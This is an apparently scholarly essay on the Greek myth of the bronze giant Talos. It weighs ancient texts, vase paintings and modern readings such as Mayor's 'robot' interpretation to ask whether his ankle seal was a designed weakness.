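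Medea also had to know about the nail. Apollodorus doesn't explain how she learned of it, though someone standing next to Talos might easily have seen a nail-head on his bronze ankle. It would be much harder to see from a ship, so Poeas either knew about the ankle beforehand or made a very lucky shot.

The crew in the *Argonautica* also has a capable archer, Clytius, who brings down one of the war god Ares' birds in Book 2. Yet nobody suggests shooting at Talos on Crete. An arrow would have seemed useless to people who believed he was bronze all over. Poeas therefore has a reason to aim low that Apollonius's crew lacks. Apollonius's Medea doesn't need to know about the weak point or be on the beach, so her method is the least demanding of all for anyone who can use it.

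### Which version is oldest

Jason Colavito, who published a book on the Argonaut legend in 2013, suggests that Poeas may have been the original killer. He takes the ichor as a remnant of an earlier Talos who was a god. Greek writers, he argues, became uncomfortable with old stories of Greek heroes committing impious acts against divine beings, so they attributed such acts to Medea, a foreigner and a witch. If that happened here, Colavito suggests, the arrow came first and Medea later took over the deed. He offers no early text or picture of Poeas killing Talos.

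The pattern has some support. In Pindar's fourth *Pythian* ode, from 462 BC, Jason kills the serpent that guards the fleece, while in Apollonius and Apollodorus Medea puts it to sleep. But responsibility also moved from Medea to Jason. Euripides' Jason accuses Medea of killing her brother Apsyrtus at the family hearth. Two centuries later, Apollonius has Jason strike the blow while Medea, as Buxton notes, averts her eyes. With such a prominent exception, the pattern cannot show which way the story of Talos changed.

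The motive is doubtful as well. On the Ruvo krater, the twins Castor and Pollux take hold of Talos as he collapses. The Athenian painter evidently saw nothing shameful in showing two of the most popular Greek heroes doing this.

Some Etruscan bronze mirrors may show Argonauts attacking Talos. Robertson describes one on which Castor and Pollux, under their Etruscan names, attack an unnamed man, and another on which they seize someone called Chaluchasu. Some scholars connect that name with *chalkos*, the Greek for bronze, and identify him as Talos. Two more mirrors, uninscribed, show bearded, winged attackers. Ludwig Curtius took them to be Zetes and Calais, the winged sons of the north wind, who also sailed on the Argo.

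John Beazley, the leading authority on Greek vases, compared the mirrors with a scene on an Etruscan vase from fairly early in the fifth century BC, but he did not suggest that the mirrors showed Talos. If all these scenes belong to the story, artists were showing heroes overpowering Talos by force before the first surviving trace of Medea's part in it. That would support half of Colavito's case, that someone other than Medea defeated Talos first, but it would not strengthen the case for Poeas, because none of these attackers is an archer.

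Colavito, in *Adrienne Mayor Claims Talos as a Greek Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the weak ankle was added late, in the Hellenistic period (which began in 323 BC), as a close copy of Achilles' heel. This cannot be right as it stands, because the bolt was already in Sophocles' play and on the Athenian vases that Knierim cites. Colavito had accepted the evidence of the vases in his earlier piece. The argument also weakens his own suggestion about Poeas, who shoots Talos in the ankle, because if the ankle were late, the only surviving form of the arrow story would be late too.

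The dates of the sources weakly favour Medea over Poeas as Talos's killer. On the Ruvo krater she stands near the dying Talos with a container, which fits the version with drugs. The Montesarchio krater, if it does show Talos, has a young man rather than Medea holding a tool at his ankle, so the removal of the nail may be just as old. No ancient picture of Poeas shooting Talos is known, and his arrow first appears in the much later *Library*.

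But a late book can preserve an early story. In Apollodorus, the child Apsyrtus is cut to pieces and thrown into the sea to delay his father's pursuit. Frazer traced this account to Pherecydes, who wrote on Greek legend in Athens in the first half of the fifth century BC, about two centuries before Apollonius. The story of the arrow could have an equally old source, but Frazer does not identify one.

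Two details make the arrow version look more like a later invention. Its wording matches the death of Achilles, and Poeas is a suspiciously convenient archer, since his son had a famous wounded foot and killed the man who shot Achilles in the ankle. Someone who knew that Talos had a weak ankle and wanted an Argonaut to hit it could easily have thought of Poeas. The promise is even harder to date. It also appears first in the *Library*, but a painter can't easily show a promise, so we can't judge its age from its absence on the vases.

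## The sealed vein at the ankle

Apollonius's membrane and Apollodorus's nail are different enough that they may have come into the story from different places.

### Membrane and nail

Apollonius describes the ankle in about three lines (4.1646–1648). The rest of Talos's body is bronze and unbreakable, but beneath the tendon at his ankle is a *syrinx haimatoessa*, a blood-filled pipe or vein, covered by a *leptos hymen*, a thin membrane. Knierim translates the phrase that follows as "the border of life and death". Apollonius does not say whether this is Talos's only vein or where else in his body it runs. He calls it bloody, although ichor comes out of it some thirty lines later.

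Apollodorus gives Talos a single vein (*phleps*, the ordinary Greek word) that runs from his neck to his ankles, with a bronze nail (*helos*) plugging the end. Apollodorus writes "ankles" but mentions only one nail, and he doesn't explain how a single vein reaches both feet. Modern summaries often simplify this. In Stanford News (2019), a tube runs from Talos's head to one of his feet. The same article describes Medea removing a bolt from his ankle in the *Argonautica*, but the poem doesn't mention a bolt.

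The membrane is weak because it is softer than the bronze around it, while the nail is as hard as the rest of Talos and weak only because it can come out. Each seal therefore suits how Talos dies in that version. A sharp rock can tear a membrane but would hardly dislodge a nail rammed into bronze, and Medea could not pull out a membrane.

Mayor's best-known description of Talos assumes that a nail sealed his vein. Smithsonian magazine's *Was Talos, the Bronze Automaton Who Guarded the Island of Crete* quotes her phrase "a nonblood circulatory system sealed with a bolt". This description fits Apollodorus's Talos well, but not the Talos of Apollonius, who has a membrane and a vein that the poet calls bloody.

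### The ancient note on "syrinx"

The word *syrinx* evidently puzzled ancient readers too. According to Knierim, the scholia on Apollonius describe a syrinx on Talos's ankle with a membrane around it, and define "syrinx" as the *perone*, which Knierim translates as "bolt". This is odd, because a syrinx is hollow and a bolt is solid. If the syrinx is the bolt, the membrane covers a bolt and the passage no longer mentions a vein. Whoever wrote the note probably knew the version of the story with the nail and tried to find it in Apollonius.

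*Perone* is also a less mechanical word than "bolt". It meant a pin, such as the pin of a brooch, and Greek doctors used it for the fibula, the thin outer bone of the lower leg, which ends at the ankle. The writer could have meant the bone, but a pin is more likely, since Apollodorus describes a nail in the same place.

The same notes are the source for Talos's fated weak point in Sophocles. An oracle can foretell that a man will die of a wound in a particular place without anyone having built him that way. But a pin in the ankle needs someone to put it there, and Sophocles named the play after a craftsman. His Talos may have had both a maker and a fate, but the fragments are not enough to tell.

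### Three painted kraters

On the Ruvo krater, nobody touches Talos's ankle. The painter coloured him white to set him apart, and he falls backwards as Castor and Pollux seize him. Theoi's *Argonauts & Giant Talos* describes the twins as mounted on horses and holding him by the arms. Medea stands at the far left with her vessel. The winged brothers Zetes and Calais, whom the painter labelled, sit in the Argo, while Poseidon and his wife Amphitrite watch from the upper right. A woman, perhaps Europa or a nymph representing Crete, runs away. Cook thought the young man on the ship's ladder was scrambling back aboard in alarm, but others think he is coming ashore.

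The painting shows no tool and no one opening a seal, so it suits a death by drugs or magic better than the removal of a nail. Mayor nevertheless uses it in *Talos, Pandora, and the Trojan Horse as Products of Technology* to illustrate the removal of the bolt. She finds a hint of the tool in the border around the rim, where the repeated motif looks to her like closed pincers or a wrench around the head of a nail. She sees a similar border on a krater of about 420 BC by the Polion Painter, which shows a satyr bringing a tool to free Hera from a throne that Hephaestus built to trap her.

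Mayor's idea, which she offers as speculation, began with a third vase. On it, the gods admire Pandora, the woman Hephaestus made, beneath a border that resembles blacksmith's tongs. The specialists she consulted agreed that the border was unusual, but saw it as a variation on a leaf pattern familiar from Greek buildings. The argument would be stronger if someone had checked that such borders are rare on vases that don't show Hephaestus's inventions. Without that check, a border pattern is weak evidence that Talos's ankle had a nail the painter did not show.

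The Montesarchio krater is the only one of the three on which someone is visibly working on the ankle. A bearded man, slightly larger than the people around him, falls into the arms of two others, probably Castor and Pollux. A kneeling young man uses an implement on a small round object at the falling man's ankle, probably the head of the nail. Behind him a woman, presumably Medea, bends forward with a bowl, and a second woman stands behind her. A small winged man with a beard hovers by the ankle and gestures towards it.

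The best argument that this scene shows Talos is the Spina fragment, which has a very similar arrangement and names Medea. The first publication understandably took the scene for the treatment of Philoctetes' foot, since the kneeling man could be a surgeon and the woman his assistant.

On that fragment Medea herself crouches at the left, with a blade in one hand and a box resting on her knee. Talos is white again, and two men hold him as he falls. A small winged figure stretches his arms towards where Talos's ankle would be. Talos's head and feet are missing, as is the upper part of a woman standing further to the right.

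Mayor thinks Medea is about to use the blade to remove the bolt. That is possible, though a blade is better suited to prising or cutting than to pulling. Medea also needs a blade and a box for her herbs. In another lost play, the *Root-Cutters*, Sophocles described her cutting plants with bronze sickles and keeping the cuttings in boxes. Talos's feet are missing from the painting, so nobody can tell whether this painter gave him a nail.

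According to Mayor, the Spina and Montesarchio vases both show tools for removing the bolt. Only the Montesarchio krater may show the bolt itself, if that is what a small circle in the painting represents.

### The dates of the vases

Dates for the Ruvo krater span about thirty-five years. Mayor dates it to about 425 BC and the University of Victoria's *Talos Painter*, a slide record, to 410, while Theoi and the Classical Art Research Centre both give 400–390. For the Montesarchio krater, Mayor gives about 450 in her text and 450–400 in her caption. The Classical Art Research Centre's entry for the Spina fragment includes a second date, "late fifth", from a catalogue of vase inscriptions.

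The uncertainty matters most for the link between the Montesarchio krater and Sophocles' *Daedalus*. Sophocles wrote for about sixty years, and nobody knows when he produced the play. The krater's painter could have taken the pin from it, or the painter and Sophocles could both have taken it from an older story.

John Beazley noticed that the falling figure of Talos on the Spina fragment repeats the one on the Ruvo krater, although a different painter made it. Both painters were probably following an older picture for at least this part of the scene. Robertson points out that Athenian artists in the years after the Peloponnesian War, which ended in 404 BC, often echoed works from around the middle of the fifth century. The lost original could therefore be decades older than either vase. It may not have included the nail, which is absent from the Ruvo version.

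### Love or Death at the ankle

The Classical Art Research Centre lists the small winged figure on the Spina fragment as Eros, the god of love. Robertson argued that he is Thanatos, or Death.

The beard on the Montesarchio krater strongly supports Robertson, because Athenian painters showed Eros as a boy or a beardless youth. If the two vases show the same scene, the winged figure on the Spina fragment should be the same person. Robertson also cites pictures in which Hypnos, or Sleep, appears as a small winged figure. One, on an oil flask in Taranto, shows Theseus abandoning Ariadne, and others show Heracles attacking the giant Alcyoneus. Sleep and Death were twin brothers and painters often paired them, so a painter could also have placed a small figure of Death beside a dying man.

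Those small figures are all Sleep, however. On the New York krater that Robertson also cites, where Sleep and Death lift Sarpedon's body, Death is as large as the other figures. Death would also have a reason to point at Talos's ankle, because his life is about to run out there. It could be argued that the figure beside Talos is Sleep, if Medea has drugged him, but Sleep would have little reason to point at an ankle.

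The choice also affects how we identify the woman at the right of the Spina fragment. With Eros beside her, she could be his mother, Aphrodite, though the Classical Art Research Centre tentatively suggests Athena. Robertson notes an Etruscan mirror that may show the capture of Talos between Athena and Turan, the Etruscan Aphrodite, so a goddess of love would not be unique to the fragment. On balance, Robertson's view is better, and it leaves the vases with no sign that Medea used love or desire against Talos.

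### The youth with the tool

Mayor calls the kneeling youth on the Montesarchio krater Jason. In her account of the myth, Medea persuades Talos to let Jason take out the bolt. Mayor repeats the identification in *Gods and Robots* (2019), a short Rorotoko piece about her book, and a caption in Smithsonian magazine also calls the youth Jason. Baines (2024) said in a Gresham College lecture that Jason loosens the bolt in an earlier version of the myth "seen in vase paintings".

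The painter did not label the youth. Jason is a reasonable guess, since he led the expedition and the woman behind the youth is probably Medea, but most of the Argo's crew were young men. Neither main text gives Jason this task. In Apollodorus, Medea takes out the nail, as the feminine participle shows, and in Apollonius, Jason only leads her along the deck. The only named figure with a blade on any of the vases is also Medea, on the Spina fragment.

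Mayor's version therefore joins the promise from the *Library* to a figure from the krater and gives that figure a name found in neither source. The painting doesn't establish that Talos agreed to anything, because the two men holding him might be supporting him as he faints or restraining him.

Baines also compares the scene with the 1963 film *Jason and the Argonauts*, with special effects by Ray Harryhausen, in which Jason opens Talos's heel. The krater was first published nine years after the film came out, so the film-makers cannot have copied the painting. More likely, the film has made it easier for modern viewers to recognise Jason in the kneeling youth.

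Mayor argues that technology both made and destroyed Talos, because someone needed an implement to remove the bolt. But people use implements on living bodies too, and the scholars who identified the figure on the Montesarchio krater as Philoctetes took the same implement for a doctor's. In Rorotoko, Mayor herself describes how one vase painter made the dying Talos more human by painting a tear on his cheek.

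### Bleeding at the ankle

Doctors did open veins at the ankle. *On the Nature of Man*, a medical treatise of about the late fifth century BC attributed to Hippocrates, describes four pairs of thick veins. One pair, the *sphagitides* or "jugulars", runs from the head down through the neck, past the spine and loins to the testicles, and along the inside of the legs to the inner ankles. For pain in the loins or testicles, the treatise recommends bleeding the patient behind the knees or at the inner ankles. Aristotle gives much the same account in his *History of Animals* and credits it to Polybus, a pupil of Hippocrates. Knierim explains that doctors normally bled a patient at some distance from the pain, along a vein that connected the two places.

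Science News' *Our fascination with robots goes all the way back to antiquity*, a review of Mayor's book, reports her argument that Talos's weak point is at the ankle because medical writers described a thick vein there as the best one for draining blood. Richard Buxton made the connection earlier. The word *syrinx* lends it some support, since the poem's recent editor Richard Hunter calls it a medical and technical term, and Mayor also takes it as a technical word for a blood vessel.

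The explanation suits Apollodorus especially well, although Apollonius uses more medical vocabulary. Apollodorus's vein, which runs from the neck to the ankles, closely resembles the jugulars in the treatise. The explanation may also account for the awkward plural "ankles", because the doctors' veins came in pairs, one for each leg. A storyteller who reduced them to a single vein could easily have kept both ankles.

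Bloodletting also explains why a small opening so far from the heart or head could empty Talos's whole body. It does not explain the nail, since doctors did not leave nails in veins. No one can show that the storytellers took the idea from medicine, because the treatise is roughly as old as the vases, and anyone who had cut an ankle could have noticed the large vein close under the skin.

Doctors bled the ankle to treat pain in the genitals, so Buxton considers what the wound might imply about Talos's sexuality and fertility. Knierim connects this with Greek stories in which a Talos is the lover of Rhadamanthys, Minos's brother, or introduces homosexuality to Crete. Knierim admits that these brief notices mention neither bronze nor unusual size, so their Talos may be a different person. Apollonius gives no hint that the scraped ankle has anything to do with sex or healing.

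Bloodletting was a treatment for people, so it would give a storyteller the same weak point whether Talos was born or built. Mayor nevertheless treats the ankle as an example of Greeks using biological knowledge to imagine manufactured beings. This fairly describes the nail in an otherwise anatomical vein in the *Library*, provided that Hephaestus made this Talos. But the nail is much stronger evidence for Mayor's reading than bloodletting is.

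### Casting a bronze man

Cook looked for the origin of the vein in bronze casting. In the lost-wax method, which Greek sculptors used for hollow bronze statues, the artist first made a rough core of clay or plaster, coated it with wax and modelled the wax in detail. He then covered the wax with a thin layer of finely powdered pottery, followed by coarser, thicker layers that formed an outer mould. Bronze rods, half an inch square in section, went through the wax into the core and stuck out like pins in a pincushion.

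The founder then heated the whole mass in a furnace or over a fire in a pit. The wax melted and ran out, while the rods kept the core and the outer mould apart. The founder poured molten bronze through a hole in each foot to fill the space the wax had left. Once the bronze had cooled, the workers broke off the mould, cut the rods smooth, removed the core through the soles of the feet and finished the surface.

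Cook suspected that the hollow space "from head to heel", with its bronze pins, inspired the story of Talos's vein and nail. He thought the fire pit might also explain why Simonides' Talos jumped into a fire. He offered all this cautiously, calling it "tempting", and it was secondary to his main theory that Talos was originally the sun.

The casting theory accounts for the metal nail, which a medical explanation cannot account for, and for a channel as long as the body. The details fit less well. A statue had many rods, which held two parts of the mould in position and were not there to keep a liquid in. The workers cut them flush and left them in place. The metal went in through openings in the feet, not the ankles. A storyteller who knew a little about foundries might have confused these details, but Cook does not identify one who did.

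Apollonius's comparison of the ichor to melting lead may seem to support Cook because it brings in molten metal, but the simile could come from medical poetry as easily as from a workshop. In Knierim's account, the rare form of the word for lead points to Numenius, a doctor who also wrote poetry. Nicander later used the same word and "ichor" to describe wounds in his poem on venomous animals.

Cook's explanation is the only one that requires a maker, because someone has to cast a statue. But it requires one only for the origin of the idea, not within the story. A story can keep a detail from the workshop after people have forgotten where it came from, and Apollodorus mentions the nail without saying who put it there. Cook's rods also had nothing to do with stopping a statue from moving, so even if they inspired the nail, they are not evidence that anyone meant it as a control.

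### The hero with one unprotected spot

A storyteller who makes a character almost invulnerable usually needs a way to kill him, and a common solution is to leave one spot unprotected. In the medieval German *Nibelungenlied*, Siegfried hardens his skin by bathing in dragon's blood, but a linden leaf falls between his shoulders and keeps the blood off that spot. His enemy learns where it is and drives a spear into it.

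Most modern readers think first of Achilles, whose mother, Thetis, held him by the heel when she dipped him in the Styx. The first surviving writer to mention the dipping is Statius, who wrote about five centuries after Sophocles. Homer's Achilles can be wounded. In Book 21 of the *Iliad*, the Trojan ally Asteropaeus grazes Achilles' arm with a spear and draws blood.

Apollonius tells a different story about Thetis in the same book as the death of Talos. To make the baby Achilles immortal, she burned away his mortal flesh in the fire at night and rubbed him with ambrosia, the food of the gods, by day. His father saw him in the flames and cried out, and she threw the child down and left. Achilles is not left with one vulnerable heel in this version. Calling Talos's ankle his "Achilles' heel" therefore explains the older evidence by a story that may not have existed yet.

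The Greek warrior Ajax is a better parallel for dating the idea. In a lost play by Aeschylus, who died in the 450s BC, Ajax tried to kill himself, but his sword bent against his body until a goddess showed him the vulnerable place near his armpit. Later writers explained that Heracles had wrapped the baby Ajax in his lion skin, leaving part of him uncovered. Athenian audiences knew the idea of a body with one weak spot before Sophocles died, and probably before anyone painted the surviving vases. Storytellers could therefore have given Talos such a spot without borrowing it from the story of Achilles.

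In these stories the weak point is usually an unintended gap left by an attempt to protect someone. Thetis's hand kept the water off, the leaf kept the blood off, and the lion skin did not reach far enough. No surviving writer tells a story like this about Talos or explains why the bronze stopped at his ankle.

The pattern fits Apollonius better than Apollodorus. Apollonius's Talos has an ordinary soft place where the bronze is missing, while the Talos of the *Library* has an extra piece of bronze, a nail, in his ankle. A storyteller could have combined the unprotected spot with a nail, but the need for a way to kill Talos does not by itself explain the nail. Nor does that need imply a maker, since it is the storyteller who needs the weak spot.

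### Why Apollonius chose a membrane

Apollonius replaced the nail or pin if it was already in the story, as it was in Sophocles and probably on the Montesarchio krater. Knierim takes this as a sign that the pun on *hymen* as a wedding song was deliberate. He adds that *leptos*, "thin" or "refined", was a literary slogan of the time. Callimachus used it for the slender poetry he preferred, and praised the scientific poem of his contemporary Aratus in the same terms.

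Apollonius could have made such a joke, and his readers could have noticed it. But "thin" is also the obvious adjective for a membrane, and the plot offers a simpler explanation for the change from a nail to a membrane. Medea stays on the ship in this version, so no one is close enough to pull out a nail. Talos has to open the vein himself, which he can do by scraping a membrane against a rock.

Cassidy thinks the word also suggests maidenhood. The modern English meaning of "hymen" makes this reading seem more certain than it is. Knierim cites Giulia Sissa's finding that the first surviving medical discussion of a virginal hymen is by Soranus, a doctor of the second century AD, who denied that it existed. Soranus was arguing against people who believed in it, so the idea predates him, but nobody can show that it was current in Apollonius's day. The link with weddings is better supported,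 because Greeks had long sung to Hymen, or Hymenaeus, at marriages.

None of these meanings requires a maker. A membrane is an ordinary part of a living body, and Apollonius gives one to his Talos, whom he calls the last of the bronze race. Readers who remembered the pin from Sophocles would have seen that Apollonius had removed the detail that most clearly needed a craftsman.

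## Was Talos made or born?

Talos's ankle can be a design weakness only if somebody designed him, and ancient writers disagree about whether anyone did. Apollonius traces him to an early race of people, some late writers say Hephaestus made him, and Apollodorus leaves both possibilities open.

### The last of the bronze race

Apollonius calls Talos the last of the bronze race and says that Zeus gave him to Europa. He mentions no craftsman in this passage, although in Book 3 he says that Hephaestus made King Aeetes a plough and a pair of bulls with bronze feet and mouths.

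The translation quoted in Smithsonian magazine suggests that Talos was made, because it describes him as "fashioned of bronze" in all but his ankle. The Greek verb, *tetykto*, comes from a word for making things, but from Homer onwards poets often used this form to mean little more than "was". E. V. Rieu, whose version appears in Theoi's *Talos*, writes only that Talos's body and limbs "were brazen". Rieu's wording is safer, since Apollonius has just explained Talos's origin by his ancestry.

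Talos's ancestry goes back to Hesiod's *Works and Days*. In lines 143–155, Zeus makes the bronze race from ash trees. They love war and eat no bread, and their armour, houses and tools are bronze because they have no iron. They kill one another and go down to Hades without leaving a name. Hesiod does not say their bodies were bronze, and none of them survive. Apollonius, or someone before him, took "bronze" to describe their bodies and made Talos the one survivor.

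In Hesiod, Zeus made the bronze race, so even Apollonius's Talos, who belongs to it, has a maker in a sense. But this doesn't show that his weak ankle was designed, because Hesiod describes the creation of whole peoples and doesn't mention anyone shaping a particular ankle. Zeus also made the race of heroes that came next, so by the same reasoning Achilles' heel would have been designed too.

The detail about bread may help to explain Talos's ichor. Homer links the gods' lack of blood to a diet without bread, and Hesiod's bronze people don't eat bread either. No ancient writer makes this connection for Talos, but a poet who knew both passages could have given ichor to a member of the bronze race without imagining that anyone had poured it into him.

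### Did Hesiod describe Talos?

Mayor traces the mechanical Talos to Hesiod. In Rorotoko she writes that Hesiod "detailed the inner workings and power source of the bronze Talos". Stanford News reports her view that Hesiod first mentioned Talos around 700 BC. In her article on Talos, Pandora and the Trojan Horse, Mayor says Hesiod described both Talos and Pandora as "made, not born".

Hesiod's lines on the bronze race do not support any of this. They don't mention Talos, Crete, Hephaestus, a vein or ichor, and Talos appears nowhere else in *Works and Days*. A lost poem by Hesiod might have mentioned him. Mayor's article cites "Hesiod Works and Days REF", where "REF" looks like an unfilled placeholder for line numbers. Her description is fair for Pandora, whom Hephaestus makes on Zeus's orders in Hesiod's account.

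Mayor uses the same citation, to Hesiod and Apollonius, for Talos's habit of heating his body and roasting people in his arms, but neither describes it. The burning embrace comes from reports of what Simonides said, and he is also the earliest writer who may have said that Hephaestus made Talos.

### Simonides and the sardonic smile

Simonides' poem is lost, but later scholars mentioned it to explain the phrase "sardonic smile", which already appears in the *Odyssey*. The three relevant reports disagree about Talos's origin.

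The earliest account comes from Zenobius, who collected proverbs in the second century AD. In the *Lyra Graeca* translation, he says that according to Simonides, before going to Crete, Talos lived in Sardinia and killed many of its inhabitants, who grinned as they died. This sentence mentions neither a maker nor bronze.

The *Suda*, a Byzantine lexicon of about the tenth century, includes Talos's leap into the fire and his deadly embrace. It calls him *hephaistoteuktos*, "made by Hephaestus". Sententiae Antiquae's *A Sardinian Laugh, A Sardonic Smile?* prints the Greek but translates the word as "fabricated", and the version on Theoi has "crafted", so English readers can easily miss the reference to Hephaestus. Both translations also differ from Cook's paraphrase over the quarrel. In the translations, the Sardinians refuse to hand Talos over to Minos, whereas in Cook's paraphrase they are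 trying to cross the sea to Minos themselves.

The third report is a note in the scholia on Plato's *Republic*. According to Ruggeri's *Talos, l'automa bronzeo contro i Sardi*, the note says that Hephaestus made Talos for Minos to guard an island, where he burned anyone who came near, and that Sophocles told something similar in his *Daedalus*. Ruggeri thinks the note derives directly from Zenobius because the wording is so close. If so, its writer either added Hephaestus or had a fuller text of Zenobius than the sentence that survives.

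The *Suda*'s adjective is the best reason to think that the maker is an old part of the story, because it is a rare, poetic word that would be odd for a dictionary compiler to invent. But Sophocles uses it in his *Philoctetes*, for the volcanic fire of Lemnos, so the *Suda* could have taken it from his *Daedalus* rather than from Simonides. Either source would put a manufactured Talos in Greek poetry before the end of the fifth century BC. That date seems likely to me, but it rests on one adjective in a book written some fourteen centuries later.

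Ruggeri suggests that Daedalus, not Hephaestus, may have made Talos in the original story. The title of Sophocles' play fits this suggestion, but it is weak evidence because the Athenians also told of a human Talos in Daedalus's family. Cook describes him as Daedalus's nephew, who invented the saw, the compasses and the potter's wheel before his jealous uncle pushed him off the Acropolis.

### A gift from Hephaestus

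Apollodorus says that, according to some, Hephaestus "gave" Talos to Minos, but he does not say that Hephaestus made him. Ancient World Magazine writes only that the gift "suggests" Hephaestus was the maker. The inference is strong, because earlier in the same chapter Apollodorus calls Aeetes' bronze-footed bulls a gift of Hephaestus, and Apollonius says Hephaestus made them.

Translators disagree about what Hephaestus gave Minos. In Aldrich's translation on Theoi, those who put Talos in the bronze race say he was a bronze man, while those who say he was Hephaestus's gift call him a bull. On this reading, the *Library* would contain no manufactured man. Frazer treats Talos's origin and his form as separate questions, and the Greek supports him. The words "who was a bronze man" come straight after the gift to Minos, and Apollodorus adds only afterwards that others call Talos a bull.

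Two other versions show how much Greek accounts of Talos's origin varied. In one, listed by Cook, Hephaestus made Talos and Zeus gave him to Europa, which combines Hephaestus as maker with the gift in Apollonius. In the other, which the travel writer Pausanias cites from the early poet Cinaethon in the second century AD, Talos is the son of Cres, after whom Crete was named, and the father of Hephaestus. Ruggeri thinks Cinaethon more probably meant Phaistos, the founder of the Cretan city, than Hephaestus, but Talos has a human-sounding father either way.

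### Living creature or machine

Kang (2011), in *Sublime Dreams of Living Machines*, a history of automata in the European imagination, argues that Talos was "not a mechanical being but very much a living creature". Mayor disputes this in a passage quoted in Circo del Herrero's *On Reading the Talos Myth*. She argues that ancient sources describe Talos as made and explain his anatomy and movements mechanically, and that his killers needed technology to remove the bolt. She adds that no living creature has a metal body and a bolted vessel containing something other than blood.

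Most of these points are weaker than they look. Ichor doesn't show that Talos was made, since Aphrodite has it in her veins and is certainly alive. Neither does his bronze body, since Apollonius gives him one and still makes him a descendant of the ash-tree people. Mayor calls the ichor his power source, but no surviving account explains how Talos moves, and he dies without ichor much as an animal dies without blood. The bolt is her best evidence, since animals do not grow bronze nails, but Apollonius's Talos doesn't have one.

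Her definitions of a robot differ in strictness. She told Smithsonian magazine that a robot moves on its own, interacts with its environment, and has inner workings and a power source, a description that also fits a dog. Washington Examiner's *Acts of Creation* reports two stricter criteria from her book, mechanical construction and conscious artifice. These exclude dogs, but they also exclude Apollonius's Talos. Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2019) contrasts her reading with the view that Greeks probably understood Hephaestus's self-moving tripods and golden maids as magical.

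Kang may well be right that Greeks thought of Talos as alive, but that does not settle whether he was made or born either, because a god can make something that lives. Hephaestus makes Pandora, who goes on to marry, and Homer gives Hephaestus's golden maids minds, voices and strength. Mayor may also be right that some Greeks thought Hephaestus had built Talos. Only her claim bears on whether his weak point was designed, since a creature that someone built can have a badly built ankle even if it is alive.

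The anatomical vocabulary doesn't help decide whether Talos was made or born. According to Smithsonian magazine, Gregory Nagy, a Harvard scholar of Greek literature, says that Apollonius chose the term "vein" over the simple word for "pipe". But Apollonius's word, *syrinx*, does mean a pipe, and Apollodorus uses the ordinary word for a vein. Apollonius therefore uses the more mechanical-sounding term for a Talos with ancestors, while Apollodorus uses the more biological one for a Talos with a nail.

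Umemoto, in *The Duality of Talos in Apollonius of Rhodes’s ‘Argonautica’*, argues that Apollonius never decides what kind of being Talos is. She points out that Apollonius introduces Talos as "bronze", without the noun "man" that translators supply. She thinks the narrator's "us", in his cry to Zeus, counts Talos as a fellow human. Umemoto is right that Apollonius leaves it uncertain how human Talos is, but he is quite definite about Talos's descent.

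### Colavito's objection

Colavito accepts that Greeks eventually came to see Talos as an artificial being, but he thinks Talos was originally a divine guardian of Crete. He thinks this guardian was probably connected with the sun, since ancient scholars recorded *talos* as a Cretan word for the sun. In his account, storytellers later took Hesiod's bronze race literally, confused Talos with Hephaestus's moving statues and with a bronze statue at Carthage, and turned a god's ichor into a fluid sealed inside a metal case. Colavito complains in *Adrienne Mayor Says Talos Was an Ancient Fantasy Robot* that Mayor knows the versions contradict one another but gives priority to a late one.

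Colavito is right that the literal reading of the bronze race needed explaining. He cites Plato's *Cratylus*, where Socrates says Hesiod's golden men were good and noble, not made of gold. He is also right that no Greek source describes anyone programming Talos.

His chronology is much less secure. He says that Simonides identified Talos with the Carthaginian statue, but in the *Suda* the statue belongs to a separate explanation of the proverb, which the compilers credit to Cleitarchus. The entry on Simonides names Hephaestus as the maker of Talos. If that detail is genuine, the idea that Talos was manufactured is about two centuries older than the *Argonautica*, the earliest surviving text to place Talos in the bronze race. The ancestry could then be the newer idea. Apollonius may have introduced it, and he may be one of the people Apollodorus means by "some".

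### Which details occur together

None of the accounts that describe Talos's death gives him a definite maker.

| Account | Origin of Talos | Seal | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinaethon, in Pausanias | Son of Cres | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Simonides, in Zenobius | Not stated | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Simonides, in the *Suda* | Made by Hephaestus | None mentioned | None mentioned |
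| Scholia on Plato's *Republic* | Made by Hephaestus for Minos | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Apollonius | Last of the bronze race | Membrane | Evil eye and a grazed ankle |
| Apollodorus | Bronze race, or gift of Hephaestus | Nail | Drugs, false promise or arrow |

Sophocles' *Daedalus* might have filled the gap, because late notes connect the play with both the bolt and the story of Talos burning people. No surviving part of it shows Medea promising Talos anything.

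No surviving ancient account tells a single story in which Hephaestus makes Talos and Medea promises him immortality, then takes out the nail. Apollodorus comes closest, including all these elements in a few lines. But he gives two versions of Talos's origin and three of his death, so this story is only one of six possible combinations.

Modern writers have long chosen between versions of the myth. William Smith's dictionary, from the 1840s, which Theoi reprints, calls Talos "the work of Hephaestus" without qualification, then describes the nail and the pretence of immortality. It also moves the burning embrace to Crete and puts the nail at the top of the vein. This combination of details is therefore much older than Mayor's book, and older than the 1963 film.

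Recent versions combine the ancient accounts in different ways. Mayor's article tells the story of Jason and the bolt, and adds that Hephaestus made Talos on a commission from Zeus. In The Economist's *Mechanical beasts and where to find them*, Medea mesmerises a robot designed by Hephaestus and then removes a rivet, which combines the gaze from Apollonius with the nail from Apollodorus. Science News keeps the gaze and the cut ankle but credits Hephaestus with making Talos. The Bryn Mawr reviewer and Stanford News both wrongly place the removal of the pin in the *Argonautica*.

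The most reasonable of these combinations joins the nail to the story that Talos was a gift from Hephaestus. Both are in the *Library*, where Apollodorus describes the nail immediately after mentioning Hephaestus, and a smith is an obvious person to hammer in a nail. But Apollodorus describes the nail as part of Talos's body whichever origin is true, so a reader who wants the ankle to have a designer has to choose the origin that involves Hephaestus.

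## The ankle seal as a kill switch or an exploitable flaw

Adrienne Mayor has described Talos's ankle as a design weakness in articles, interviews and a video lesson. In the lesson's script, which is on the subtitling site Amara, the bolt is "a weak point in Hephaestus' design". She told Smithsonian magazine that the ankle is Talos's "industrial weak spot" and that even the most advanced creation has weaknesses "some hacker" can use. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The Ancient Forerunner of AI*, she warns of "a techno-wizard like Medea hacking the system". In *The Bronze Robot of Ancient Greek Myth and His Afterlife* (2019), which she adapted from the first chapter of her book *Gods and Robots*, she is a little more careful and puts "hack" in quotation marks.

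These phrases contain two separate claims. One is that someone designed the weak point, and the other is that a hacker could find and exploit it, which would be possible wherever it came from. Mayor makes both claims about the bolt. She also counts Talos's emotions as a vulnerability, but she thinks Hephaestus did not expect him to have any, so in her account the bolt is the only weakness Hephaestus designed.

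### How Medea finds the bolt

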